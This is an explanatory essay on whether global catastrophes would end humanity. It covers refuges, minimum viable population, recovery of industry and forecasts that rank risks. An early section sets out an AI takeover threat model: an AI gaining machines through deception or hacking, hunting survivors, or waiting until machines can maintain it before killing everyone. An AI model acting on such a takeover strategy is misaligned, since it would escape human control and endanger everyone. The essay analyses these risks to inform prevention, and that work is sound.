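A refuge might help people survive an AI that was concerned only about rivals. A few hundred farmers in a remote valley could not build a superintelligence, and finding them might not be worth the trouble. But they would die along with everyone else if the AI's factories overheated the planet. Beckstead counted runaway AI among the "overkill" catastrophes that would kill even people in refuges.

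Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument assumes a sudden leap in AI's abilities and doesn't defend that assumption well enough. If AI improves gradually, people may be able to learn from the failures of weaker systems before facing one that could defeat them.

The chess comparison also assumes that greater intelligence can overcome any material disadvantage. A strong program can give an ordinary player a large advantage and still win, but it cannot win without pieces. An AI would begin with only the machines and permissions that people had given it or that it could get by deception or hacking. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system able to describe an action may not be able to carry it out.

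Another objection is that a superintelligence might spare people because it would lose so little by doing so. The Earth receives only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have argued that even slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them. Yudkowsky replies that an AI would still need a reason to make even a small sacrifice, just as a billionaire does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

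No superintelligence has ever taken control, so nobody can settle this dispute by observation. If Christiano and Greenblatt are right, some or all of humanity might survive a takeover, but only because the AI chose to let them. How far apart they lived or how well they had hidden would make little difference.

People who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument put their effort into prevention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to safe existing applications. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute.

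### The steps between losing control and extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki break the route from an AI failure to an existential catastrophe into stages. Applied to extinction, the sequence is:

1. AI contributes to a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. Those effects spread widely.
4. People try to stop them and fail.
5. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows.
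6. The remaining ways of surviving fail.
7. Everyone dies.

The stages may overlap or occur in a different order, but each transition needs its own evidence. For example, an AI failure might disrupt electricity, communications and food deliveries worldwide because each of these systems depends on the others. That would explain how a local failure became a global catastrophe, but not why people who grow their own food and have never had electricity would die.

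The probability assigned to each transition must assume that the earlier ones have already happened. An AI that had defeated every attempt to stop it, for example, would probably be unusually capable, which would also make it better at finding survivors. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six transitions happen. That chance would be 1 in 64 if each probability were 50%, and about 53% if each were 90%.

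RAND's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is over whether one cause could overcome every obstacle to human extinction. Vermeer's team at RAND treats the obstacles as separate constraints, any of which might save some people. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI far more capable than humanity would defeat all of them. If they are right, additional obstacles would add little safety.

Even a very capable AI, however, would have to keep its machines running. If it killed most people while it still needed them to maintain power stations and make replacement parts, it might shut down before it could kill the rest. An AI that could plan ahead would have good reason to wait until machines could do that work. To prevent extinction, people would have to regain control while the AI still depended on them.

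## Could the survivors die out later?

A group that survives a catastrophe can still die out if it has too few people or can't feed itself. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when a catastrophe leaves somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people alive. A later disaster could wipe out a larger group, but it would have to reach people in many places.

### How few people are too few?

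The minimum viable population depends on how well a group can withstand inbreeding, bad luck in births and deaths, and local disasters.

Most people carry a few gene variants that cause illness only in a child who inherits them from both parents. Parents in a small group are more likely to be related, so more of their children inherit two copies. The group also loses genetic variety over time. If N people have children at random, the share of variety that remains after t generations is

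(1 − 1/(2N))^t

Ten people would lose about 40% of their variety in ten generations, while a hundred would lose about 5%.

Luck matters because a small group can have too few daughters, or lose several young mothers in one winter. In a simple model, each woman has daughters at a rate b and dies at a rate d. If b is greater than d, the chance that a group of N women eventually leaves no descendants is

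(d/b)^N

If births outpace deaths by 5%, a group that starts with ten women dies out 61% of the time, and one that starts with a hundred dies out less than 1% of the time. If births outpace deaths by 50%, even the group that starts with ten dies out only about 2% of the time.

A larger population gives much less protection against a local disaster. If a flood or drought kills everyone in a valley once every 500 years on average, a group living there has an 18% chance of being wiped out that way within a century, whether it has 50 members or 5,000. For humanity to outlast such a disaster, there would have to be survivors living somewhere else.

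Hanson assumes a minimum viable population of 100 people, Rodriguez estimates 100 to 1,000, and RAND estimates a few thousand in its work on AI. Conservation biologists often give larger numbers. In 2007 the ecologists Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook collected estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169 individuals.

These numbers are estimates of different things. Rodriguez's range is based on the genetic diversity needed to repopulate the Earth, and she considers natural disasters separately. Conservation biologists usually include disasters and bad luck in their estimates, and they often require something like a 99% chance of surviving 40 generations, or about 1,000 years for humans. They also tend to study animals in shrinking habitats, where populations can't grow. Human survivors might have most of a continent to expand into, so their population could quickly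 grow large enough to be out of danger.

The two lowest estimates are also less independent than they look. A commenter on Rodriguez's post traced the range of 100 to 1,000 to Hanson's chapter and the papers it cites. Rodriguez adds that a group below the minimum would have more inherited disease but might still survive and grow.

### What small founding groups show

Rodriguez cites research that traces the about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today to 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases, including Tay-Sachs. This is good evidence that a few hundred founders can have enough genetic diversity, but much weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because the founders lived among millions of other Europeans and could trade with them.

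The first settlers of the Americas and Polynesia had no such neighbours. Matheny, whom Beckstead quotes, puts each population at fewer than 100 founders. Geneticists infer such numbers from living descendants and can miss settlers whose family lines ended, so the original groups were probably larger. Nelson Fagundes and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the Americas had about 250 founders.

Pitcairn Island, in the South Pacific, started with even fewer people. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with 18 Polynesians. By 1800 violence and illness had left only one man alive, along with the women and their children. Yet the population grew by about 3% a year and reached 193 by 1856.

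Other Polynesians had lived on Pitcairn long before the mutineers arrived. They left stone tools and carvings, but nobody knows whether they died there or sailed away. The Norse colony in Greenland had perhaps 2,000 people and lasted more than 400 years before it disappeared. The last written record of it describes a wedding in 1408.

Groups that fail leave no descendants for geneticists to study and often no written account. The successes prove that a small group can survive, but we can't use them to estimate how often one does. The Greenland group was well above Rodriguez's range and still disappeared.

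### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez asks whether each of three catastrophes would cause extinction within about a generation. She uses the term "civilisational collapse" only for a collapse that lasts more than six months.

| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | How likely she thinks extinction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
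| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

#### Half of humanity dead

In the first case, a catastrophe such as a pandemic kills half the population but leaves buildings and machines intact. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects the remaining food and other goods to last the 4 billion survivors between several months and a year. Armed groups would fight over these supplies until perhaps 10 to 100 million people remained, and the supplies might last that many people a decade.

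She calls this the grace period, because people could use it to learn how to live without industry. Many would already know how. She estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and that even under pessimistic assumptions more than 50 million of them would still have the land, tools and skills they needed.

Everyone else would have a lot to learn. In the 1840s more than 100 men on John Franklin's expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Explorers in Australia died where local people knew how to prepare nardoo, a desert plant that gradually depletes the body of vitamin B1 if it isn't prepared properly. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have libraries, and that a popular survival handbook contains nearly all the information the explorers lacked. Survivors would also have knives, lighters and waterproof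 sheets. She guesses that 5 to 25% of people without experience could stay alive while they learned.

Surviving farmers are a better reason than surviving libraries to be confident that people could feed themselves. Books are a poor substitute for practice, and a family that misjudges its first planting season may starve before it can try again.

One commenter thought even this case was too gloomy. If half of humanity died, food stores per person would double, and the survivors could choose the best farms, power stations and oil wells to keep running. Food production per person did not break down after the Black Death. Another commenter worried that frightened workers would stay at home, and had found that the army probably couldn't replace them. If people then stopped cooperating in groups larger than about 100, they might have to hunt and gather, but by then billions of hungry people might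 have eaten many of the wild animals and plants.

#### Nine in ten dead

The second case is a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter. Rodriguez assumes the war destroys 55% of the world's supplies, matching the share of people who live in countries that have nuclear weapons or are allied with countries that do. She expects hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and fighting. They could return to ordinary farming once the climate recovered, after about ten years at most.

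Abandoned nuclear power stations would be an extra danger. The world has about 440 civilian reactors, and some need backup generators to keep their fuel cool. But even if many melted down, large areas would be far from any of them. Australia covers nearly 3 million square miles and has one reactor. The Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, most of it at levels that would not kill people.

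Survivors might also fight another war. Rodriguez thinks people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use nuclear or biological weapons. A commenter objected that survivors might regain access to these weapons before they had working governments or treaties. Some might want revenge, and others might attack because they feared a neighbour was about to. These are good reasons to expect more deaths, but to kill everyone, the attackers would still have to find groups scattered across several continents.

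#### One person in ten thousand left

After a war with both nuclear and biological weapons, 800,000 survivors might be spread so thinly that no group would be large enough to last. Rodriguez imagines 80,000 groups of ten people spread evenly over the world's land. Each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, roughly 40 kilometres across, to find another group. Groups of 100 would each have to search an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area, roughly 140 kilometres across.

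Survivors would tend to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. They could light fires on hills or build simple radios like those prisoners of war made from razor blades and pencils. Rodriguez expects some cars to run for years, because she thinks petrol keeps for five years and diesel for ten. A commenter said petrol keeps for only three to six months. Over a generation, people could cover the distances between groups on foot.

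The calculation leaves out mountains and seas, and assumes that people want to meet. After a deadly epidemic, they might hide from strangers. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all keep hiding for a generation, because larger groups could divide up work and the disease would probably die out.

Food would be less of a problem with so few people, because even the scarcest supplies would last them 50 years if nothing spoiled. Natural disasters are a greater concern, and Rodriguez expects them to reduce the population to tens of thousands over the following decades. But in 1931, the deadliest year for natural disasters in the past century, they killed less than 0.2% of the people alive. They can destroy a settlement, but they rarely strike a whole continent at once.

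### Where extinction becomes more likely than not

Rodriguez puts the turning point between 99.999% and 99.9999% dead, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. She reasons that tens of thousands of people or fewer might not withstand failed harvests and natural disasters.

That guess implies that small groups of survivors would very probably die out. Suppose the survivors live in independent groups of 1,000. For extinction to be as likely as not, each group would need a 99.1% chance of dying out if there were 80,000 survivors, or about a 92% chance if there were 8,000. If each group had an even chance of lasting, extinction would be as likely as not only if there were a single group.

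Several readers thought Rodriguez had overestimated the risk. One noted that 800 million survivors would roughly equal the world population in 1750, and that yields of some major crops have risen more than sevenfold since then. Another thought the greatest danger would come from a future war with millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones hunting survivors.

Others were more pessimistic. People living in ruins might depend on scavenging, which supplies less each year and teaches few useful skills, while warlords fought over what was left. Feral dogs might attack survivors. Another objection was that Rodriguez's calculation for the first case starts with 4 billion people, although she expects fighting to kill at least 97% of them. It should start with those who remain, but this makes little difference if 10 million people are left in groups of up to 10,000, because there would still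 be at least 1,000 groups.

Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and she spent only about an hour researching whether scattered groups would find each other. Her turning point is therefore best treated as a rough guess. The case for survival is much stronger if millions of people remain, because it then doesn't depend on whether the minimum viable population is 100 or 5,000.

### Two catastrophes in a row

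Even if the survivors of one catastrophe were too numerous to die out on their own, they might be few enough for a second catastrophe to kill them all. This happens in Tonn and MacGregor's scenario, which ends with the last human suffocating by the year 3000. *The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009) describes a faster sequence, from 2010 to about 2080. In it, global warming causes famine, floods and wars over resources. People then release a series of deadly engineered organisms, and finally an impact from space brings earthquakes, tsunamis and an ice age.

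Both are narratives that show how a series of disasters could fit together, but they give no evidence that such a series is likely. Beckstead replies that unrelated disasters will hardly ever coincide. The impact in Carpenter and Bishop's scenario is a good example, because neither warming nor disease makes an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. Ord estimates the chance of an impact by an asteroid at least a kilometre across at 1 in 120,000 per century, so the chance of one in the 50 years after a pandemic is about 1 in 240,000.

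The earlier steps are easier to connect. For any two disasters A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a world war and the release of an engineered disease each have a 1% chance in a century. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If a war raises the chance of a release to 20%, the chance of both becomes 1 in 500. But if the war causes the release, the two count as a single catastrophe under the definition used here, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake.

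Even an unrelated second disaster could be deadlier because of the first. For example, a nuclear war could leave nobody able to deflect an asteroid. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh points to earlier mass extinctions, such as the one 66 million years ago, when an asteroid may have done more harm because huge volcanic eruptions had already put life under stress.

But ÓhÉigeartaigh considers human extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined. One reason is that a first disaster can also block the next one. A war that ended shipping and air travel would make it harder for a later epidemic to reach distant islands. To cause extinction, the second disaster has to kill everyone who survived the first, and they may have survived because they were hard to reach.

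### If solar geoengineering stopped

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth with reflective particles, but Kemp and colleagues warned that a war or another disaster could interrupt it. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which a separate catastrophe causes civilisation to collapse and the flights stop. Temperatures would then rise rapidly, after the survivors had already lost their governments, trade and many of their farms.

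If the particles had been offsetting 3°C of warming, most of that warming could return within a decade or two. The Earth now warms by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. Farmers would have little time to find crops that suited the new climate. If the first catastrophe were a nuclear war, smoke might delay the warming, and survivors would then go from extreme cold to a hotter climate than before the war.

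In *When Global Catastrophes Collide* (Scientific American), Baum (2014) thinks the sequence could even end in human extinction. He argues that whether geoengineering is a good idea depends partly on how likely another catastrophe is.

*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* describes continuing disagreement about how serious and how manageable such a sudden rise would be. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that it would happen only if the cooling had been large and nobody restarted it within a few months. Many countries would want to restart it, and they could keep spare aircraft in several places. A local disaster would therefore probably not cause a sudden rise, but a worldwide collapse might.

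The warming could kill many more people. But it would mostly return the climate to the temperature that greenhouse gases would have produced anyway, and cooler regions would remain habitable even with far more than 3°C of warming. The warming could therefore cause extinction only if the first catastrophe had already left very few people, or had left survivors only in places that become too hot.

### Slow and systemic causes

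Most research on global catastrophes considers one risk at a time, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that researchers should also examine what makes humanity vulnerable and exposed to a hazard. A moderate drought can do terrible damage if every country depends on the same few exporters. Kemp and colleagues made a similar argument about climate change. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that the way the global system works as a whole adds to the risk, partly by amplifying shocks.

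Rodriguez describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. Participants each ran an imaginary power company that supplied ten cities, and decided how much spare capacity to keep. Some could move surplus power from one city to another. In computer simulations, their companies were 35 times more likely than the others to fail in all ten cities at once. Sharing helps with ordinary shortages, but it can encourage companies to keep too little in reserve for a rare shock that affects every city.

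The experiment supports the claim that connected systems can collapse together, but it doesn't show how people who have never had electricity would die. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula for the probability of extinction, p = c × g × e, systemic weaknesses mainly increase c, the chance that a catastrophe happens, and g, the chance that it becomes global. They have less effect on e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

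That could change if most subsistence farmers moved to cities and isolated peoples came to depend on trade, because far fewer people would then be outside the system when it failed. This shift might take generations and would not look like a catastrophe while it was happening.

Slow causes might also lead to extinction without a single lethal event. Jones (2009), in *Gaia bites back*, imagines self-reinforcing warming that eventually makes the planet too hot for people, while technology and prosperity continue almost to the end. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses chemicals that interfere with hormones and may reduce fertility, though he thinks it is too early to call them an extinction threat. A chemical that made everyone infertile would be more dangerous than a collapsing economy, because it could affect both farmers and city dwellers.

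Falling birth rates could also end humanity without any disaster. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady, each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last. Eight billion people would become 1,000 in about 47 generations, or 1,400 years. But birth rates vary widely between groups. The Amish population of North America doubles about every 20 years, and if even one such group kept its birth rate high, it would eventually make up most of the population. To cause extinction, a slow decline would have to affect every group for centuries, which would give people time to notice and respond.

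### Could survivors rebuild industry?

In a 2015 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell (on the website of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving), the author made a highly uncertain guess that civilisation was significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a global catastrophe. The author explained that nobody understands what drives the progress of civilisation, and that history has essentially no example of a disaster that killed a large share of the world's population.

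Farming would probably return even if people lost it, because societies in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas each developed it independently. Industrialisation is harder to judge. It began only once, in Britain, and then spread so quickly that nobody can know whether it would have started elsewhere. If Mokyr is right that it depended on unusual European habits of science and industry, recovery would be less certain. However, survivors would know that engines and vaccines were possible, and could study broken engines.

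They would also inherit huge amounts of refined metal in buildings and vehicles. Energy might be a bigger obstacle, since people have already burned much of the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Some coal still lies close enough to the surface for simple mining, and people could use charcoal to make iron, as some Brazilian companies do today. Water wheels and small dams could also provide power. These sources would support some industry, but it might grow more slowly than Britain's did.

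Population could also limit recovery. Hanson expects 100 survivors to retrace our ancestors' path, starting with hunting and gathering, taking up farming once there were enough people, and returning to industry only when the farming population was large and dense. The table shows how long different numbers of survivors would take to reach 800 million, roughly the world population when industrialisation began.

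| Survivors | At 1% growth a year | At 0.1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 230 years | 2,300 years |
| 800,000 | 690 years | 6,900 years |
| 8,000 | 1,160 years | 11,500 years |
| 100 | 1,600 years | 15,900 years |

The slower rate is close to the long-run average before industrialisation, and Pitcairn's population grew at three times the higher rate. Survivors may not need 800 million people to industrialise again. Britain had fewer than 10 million when it began to industrialise, though it also traded with much of the world. A few thousand survivors would probably need centuries to reach either number, and by then they could have lost most of their knowledge of how to run a modern economy.

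The longer recovery takes, the more time there is for a second catastrophe. If eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, the shortest published estimate, the chance of at least one is about 1% in 200 years and 6% in 1,000 years. Survivors would be most vulnerable early in that period, while they were few and lived in only a few places.

If the survivors grew numerous but never rebuilt industry, they could still last a very long time. *Homo sapiens* has lived without industry for almost all of its history. Even if natural disasters had a 1 in 87,000 chance of causing extinction each year, which is probably too high, people would have an even chance of surviving for another 60,000 years.

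## Which risks should come first if most catastrophes leave survivors?

A catastrophe that leaves millions of people alive can still threaten humanity's future, because the survivors may fail to recover. If there is even a 1 or 2% chance of that, a fairly likely catastrophe of this kind can be a greater threat than a rare one that might kill everyone. If extinction were the only outcome that mattered, the few catastrophes that could kill everyone would come first, even if they were unlikely.

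### Peace, 99% dead and everyone dead

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

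A count of deaths supports the majority. With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill another 80 million. Parfit's answer depends on the people who would have lived later. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If humanity lasted one million more years, with 100 million births a year, 100 trillion people would be born, more than 12,000 times the number who would die in the 99% catastrophe.

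Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, will tend to agree with Parfit. He thought that people who care most about science, art or moral progress could agree too, because extinction would end all three. But on some views, nobody is harmed by never being born, so extinction is bad mainly for the people who die. Some people care about the distant future but put preventing suffering first, and they may see no gain in making future generations more likely to exist.

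People's answers also depend on what they are asked to consider. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a 2019 survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

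Parfit's argument also depends on the survivors recovering. If the chance that they never recover is r, near-extinction destroys humanity's long-term prospects with probability r, and extinction is 1/r times as bad for those prospects. That makes extinction a hundred times as bad if r is 1%, but only twice as bad if r is 50%. Someone can therefore share all of Parfit's values and still care a great deal about preventing a war that kills 99% of people.

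### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

The formula p = c × g × e also shows how people can reduce a risk. Prevention lowers c, the chance of a catastrophe. Response lowers g, the chance that it becomes global, and resilience lowers e, the chance that it then kills everyone.

Halving c, g or e halves p. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 1%, then p is 0.1%, and halving any one factor lowers it to 0.05%. Cutting e by half a percentage point, from 1% to 0.5%, therefore lowers p as much as cutting c by 10 points, from 20% to 10%.

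Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people could halve the most times with the money available. A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid does worldwide damage as soon as it hits, so trying to lower g would achieve little, and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. An epidemic grows through many small steps, which gives people more chances to respond, and an early response can achieve far more than a late one. The cheapest measures of each kind run out as spending rises, so a large budget should usually cover all three factors.

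Resilience can also help against dangers nobody has identified, which is Jebari's argument for refuges. Food that would keep people alive through a nuclear winter would also help after a volcanic eruption or an unforeseen event that ruined harvests, but it would do little against an AI searching for survivors.

The halving rule compares ways of reducing a single risk, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between different risks. The absolute change in p matters for that choice. Halving an extinction risk of 1 in 200,000 lowers the chance of extinction by less than cutting a risk of 1 in 2,000 by 1%.

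### How a small chance of no recovery changes the order

Consider two invented risks with those probabilities. Risk A is fairly likely but hardly ever kills everyone, with c = 10%, g = 50% and e = 0.01%. Risk B is much less likely but far deadlier, with c = 1%, g = 50% and e = 10%. Then

A: 10% × 50% × 0.01% = 0.0005%

B: 1% × 50% × 10% = 0.05%

B is a hundred times as likely to cause extinction, so anyone concerned only with extinction should worry about B.

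Now suppose that whenever humanity survives, it has a chance r of never recovering. The chance that a risk ends in either extinction or permanent failure to recover is

c × g × (e + (1 − e)r)

| Chance of never recovering (r) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0005% | 0.05% |
| 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 1.1% | 0.055% | 0.055% |
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

Risk A causes ten times as many global catastrophes as risk B. That difference doesn't affect the future if survivors always recover, but it makes A the higher priority once the chance that they don't recover exceeds about 1.1%.

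The two risks would probably have different values of r, because a catastrophe that came close to killing everyone would leave fewer people to rebuild. If B's survivors had a 50% chance of never recovering, A would be the larger risk only if its own r exceeded about 5.5%. The larger risk may also be harder to reduce, in which case money could do more good if spent on the smaller one.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

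The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. Some people could therefore survive what the tournament counted as extinction.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Both groups thus expected most catastrophes to leave survivors, but the experts considered catastrophe about three times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters nine times.

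The ratio varies much more between causes. The table uses medians reported by Hadshar, which come from superforecasters except in the last row. The last column gives the value of r at which catastrophes that people survive would threaten humanity's future as much as extinction from the same cause.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 to 1 | 0.2% |
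| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 to 1 | 1.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 to 1 | 1.9% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 to 1 | 9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 to 1 | 22% |
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 | 33% |

AI stands out because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to cause extinction. Several still doubted that it would, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI might have little reason to make the effort to kill them.

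These ratios are rough because dividing one group's median by another median doesn't give the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public, cited in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that wording probably affected superforecasters and experts less, but the tournament did not test this. The experts were also an unusual group, as about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists had been discussing extinction risks for years.

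Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, but some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. They had given chances of 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

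This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and a person's accuracy had no clear connection with their view of long-term risk. But faster progress is relevant to the AI forecasts. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070.

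### Should AI and engineered pandemics come before nuclear war?

On the superforecasters' figures, the total danger to humanity's future, in percentage points, is about 0.38 + 1.75r from AI and 0.07 + 3.93r from nuclear weapons, where r is the chance that survivors of a catastrophe never recover. AI is the greater danger if r is below about 14%, so anyone who thinks survivors would very probably recover should put AI first. Someone much less confident of recovery should put nuclear war first.

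Engineered pandemics never rank above nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures, which give nuclear weapons a higher chance of causing both catastrophe and extinction. Ord's estimates give the opposite order. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and only 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He also gives a 1 in 20 chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which implies that about one such war in 50 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. That share would have to rise to about two in three for nuclear war to match his figure for pandemics. The disagreement over pandemics is therefore mainly about how likely an engineered disease is to destroy humanity's future, and a better estimate of the chance of recovery would do little to resolve it.

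Climate change is hard to compare with these risks because the tournament's forecasts by cause don't include it, and much of its danger may come through other risks, such as war. If warming raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 4% to 4.4%, for example, that increase would be half the entire forecast for engineered pathogens. A ranking that counted only deaths from heat and failed harvests would leave out this indirect risk.

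The tournament's participants also had to divide an imaginary extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, between the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. But after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, and nuclear war received the most. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have thought nuclear war deserved more money in total but AI was further from having enough.

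### The case for preventing catastrophes that people survive

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Beckstead argued against the view that preventing extinction matters far more than preventing any smaller disaster. That view follows if the distant future matters overwhelmingly and humanity would recover from anything short of extinction, as some people have assumed. Beckstead accepted the first premise for the sake of argument and disputed the second.

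He compared events that kill hundreds of millions of people with events that kill everyone. For almost every hazard, he thought the survivable events were so much more likely that even an uncertain chance of permanent damage made them roughly as important as extinction. He recommended working on both, with AI as a possible exception. The later forecasts fit this pattern. The value of r at which survivable catastrophes matter as much as extinction is 2% or less for pathogens and nuclear weapons, but over 20% for AI.

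An event could leave 7 billion people alive and still do permanent damage. Beckstead worried about the institutions that produce scientific and social progress. A disaster might strike the few regions that do most innovative science and kill researchers who teach their skills by working beside students. Progress might then stall for decades in a world that already had dangerous weapons. Authoritarian governments might gain power over open societies and use new technology to keep it. Less careful scientists might build advanced AI under such a government. In several of these futures humanity would have recovered its population and industry, so r has to include the chance of rebuilding a much worse civilisation.

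Past catastrophes are little help in estimating r. By Beckstead's figures, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5% of humanity or less, and progress continued. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries. One reader pointed out that the plague seems to have helped survivors in western Europe, where wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that a modern society might react quite differently.

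A smaller disaster could also make people prepare better for a larger one. Beckstead doubted that it would help them prepare for other kinds of danger, since the 1918 influenza did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Another reader suggested that a setback could give institutions more time to mature before technologies such as advanced AI arrived. Beckstead thought a catastrophe could slow social progress as much as it slowed technology.

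Shulman largely agreed with Beckstead about the total danger but objected that governments rarely give extra attention to the most extreme version of a hazard, such as nuclear winter, so additional work there might achieve more. Beckstead answered that the less extreme versions were often about as neglected, and gave engineered pandemics as an example. Shulman accepted that neglect was only one of several things to consider.

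### If civilisation collapses more than once

A civilisation that recovers can collapse again. Models of repeated collapse therefore ask whether humanity would ever reach lasting safety, for example by settling other star systems, and treat each civilisation as one attempt. Let a be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that it ends in collapse. Otherwise it ends in extinction. If people rebuild after a collapse with probability R, the chance of eventual success, S, is

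S = a + d × R × S

which gives S = a/(1 − dR).

With invented values of 50% for a, 40% for d and 90% for R, humanity has a 78% chance of eventual success. Just after a collapse, that chance is 70%, a relative drop of 10%, which equals the chance of failing to rebuild.

A collapse does more harm if each civilisation makes success harder for the next, perhaps by using up easily mined coal and phosphorus. Suppose that after the first collapse every attempt has only a 30% chance of success and a 60% chance of another collapse. Humanity then starts with a 73% chance of eventual success, which falls to 59% after a collapse. The collapse therefore removes about a fifth of that chance, even though people still rebuild nine times out of ten. In the earlier formula, r should then be about 20%, well above the 10% chance of not rebuilding.

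If most catastrophes leave survivors, that could change which ones matter most. A nuclear war would destroy metal, machines and buildings that a pandemic would leave for later societies to reuse. But people living in the ruins of an earlier civilisation might be more careful with dangerous technology, which would improve their chances.

The same reasoning can make ordinary setbacks look enormous. Suppose the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year until humanity reaches safety, and a global depression delays that by ten years. The delay adds about a 2% chance of collapse. If a collapse would reduce humanity's prospects by a fifth, the depression reduces them by an expected 0.4%, which is over five times the chance superforecasters gave of extinction from nuclear war by 2100. This result is at least as much a reason to distrust long chains of guesses as to prioritize preventing depressions.

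### If the risks are smaller than people think

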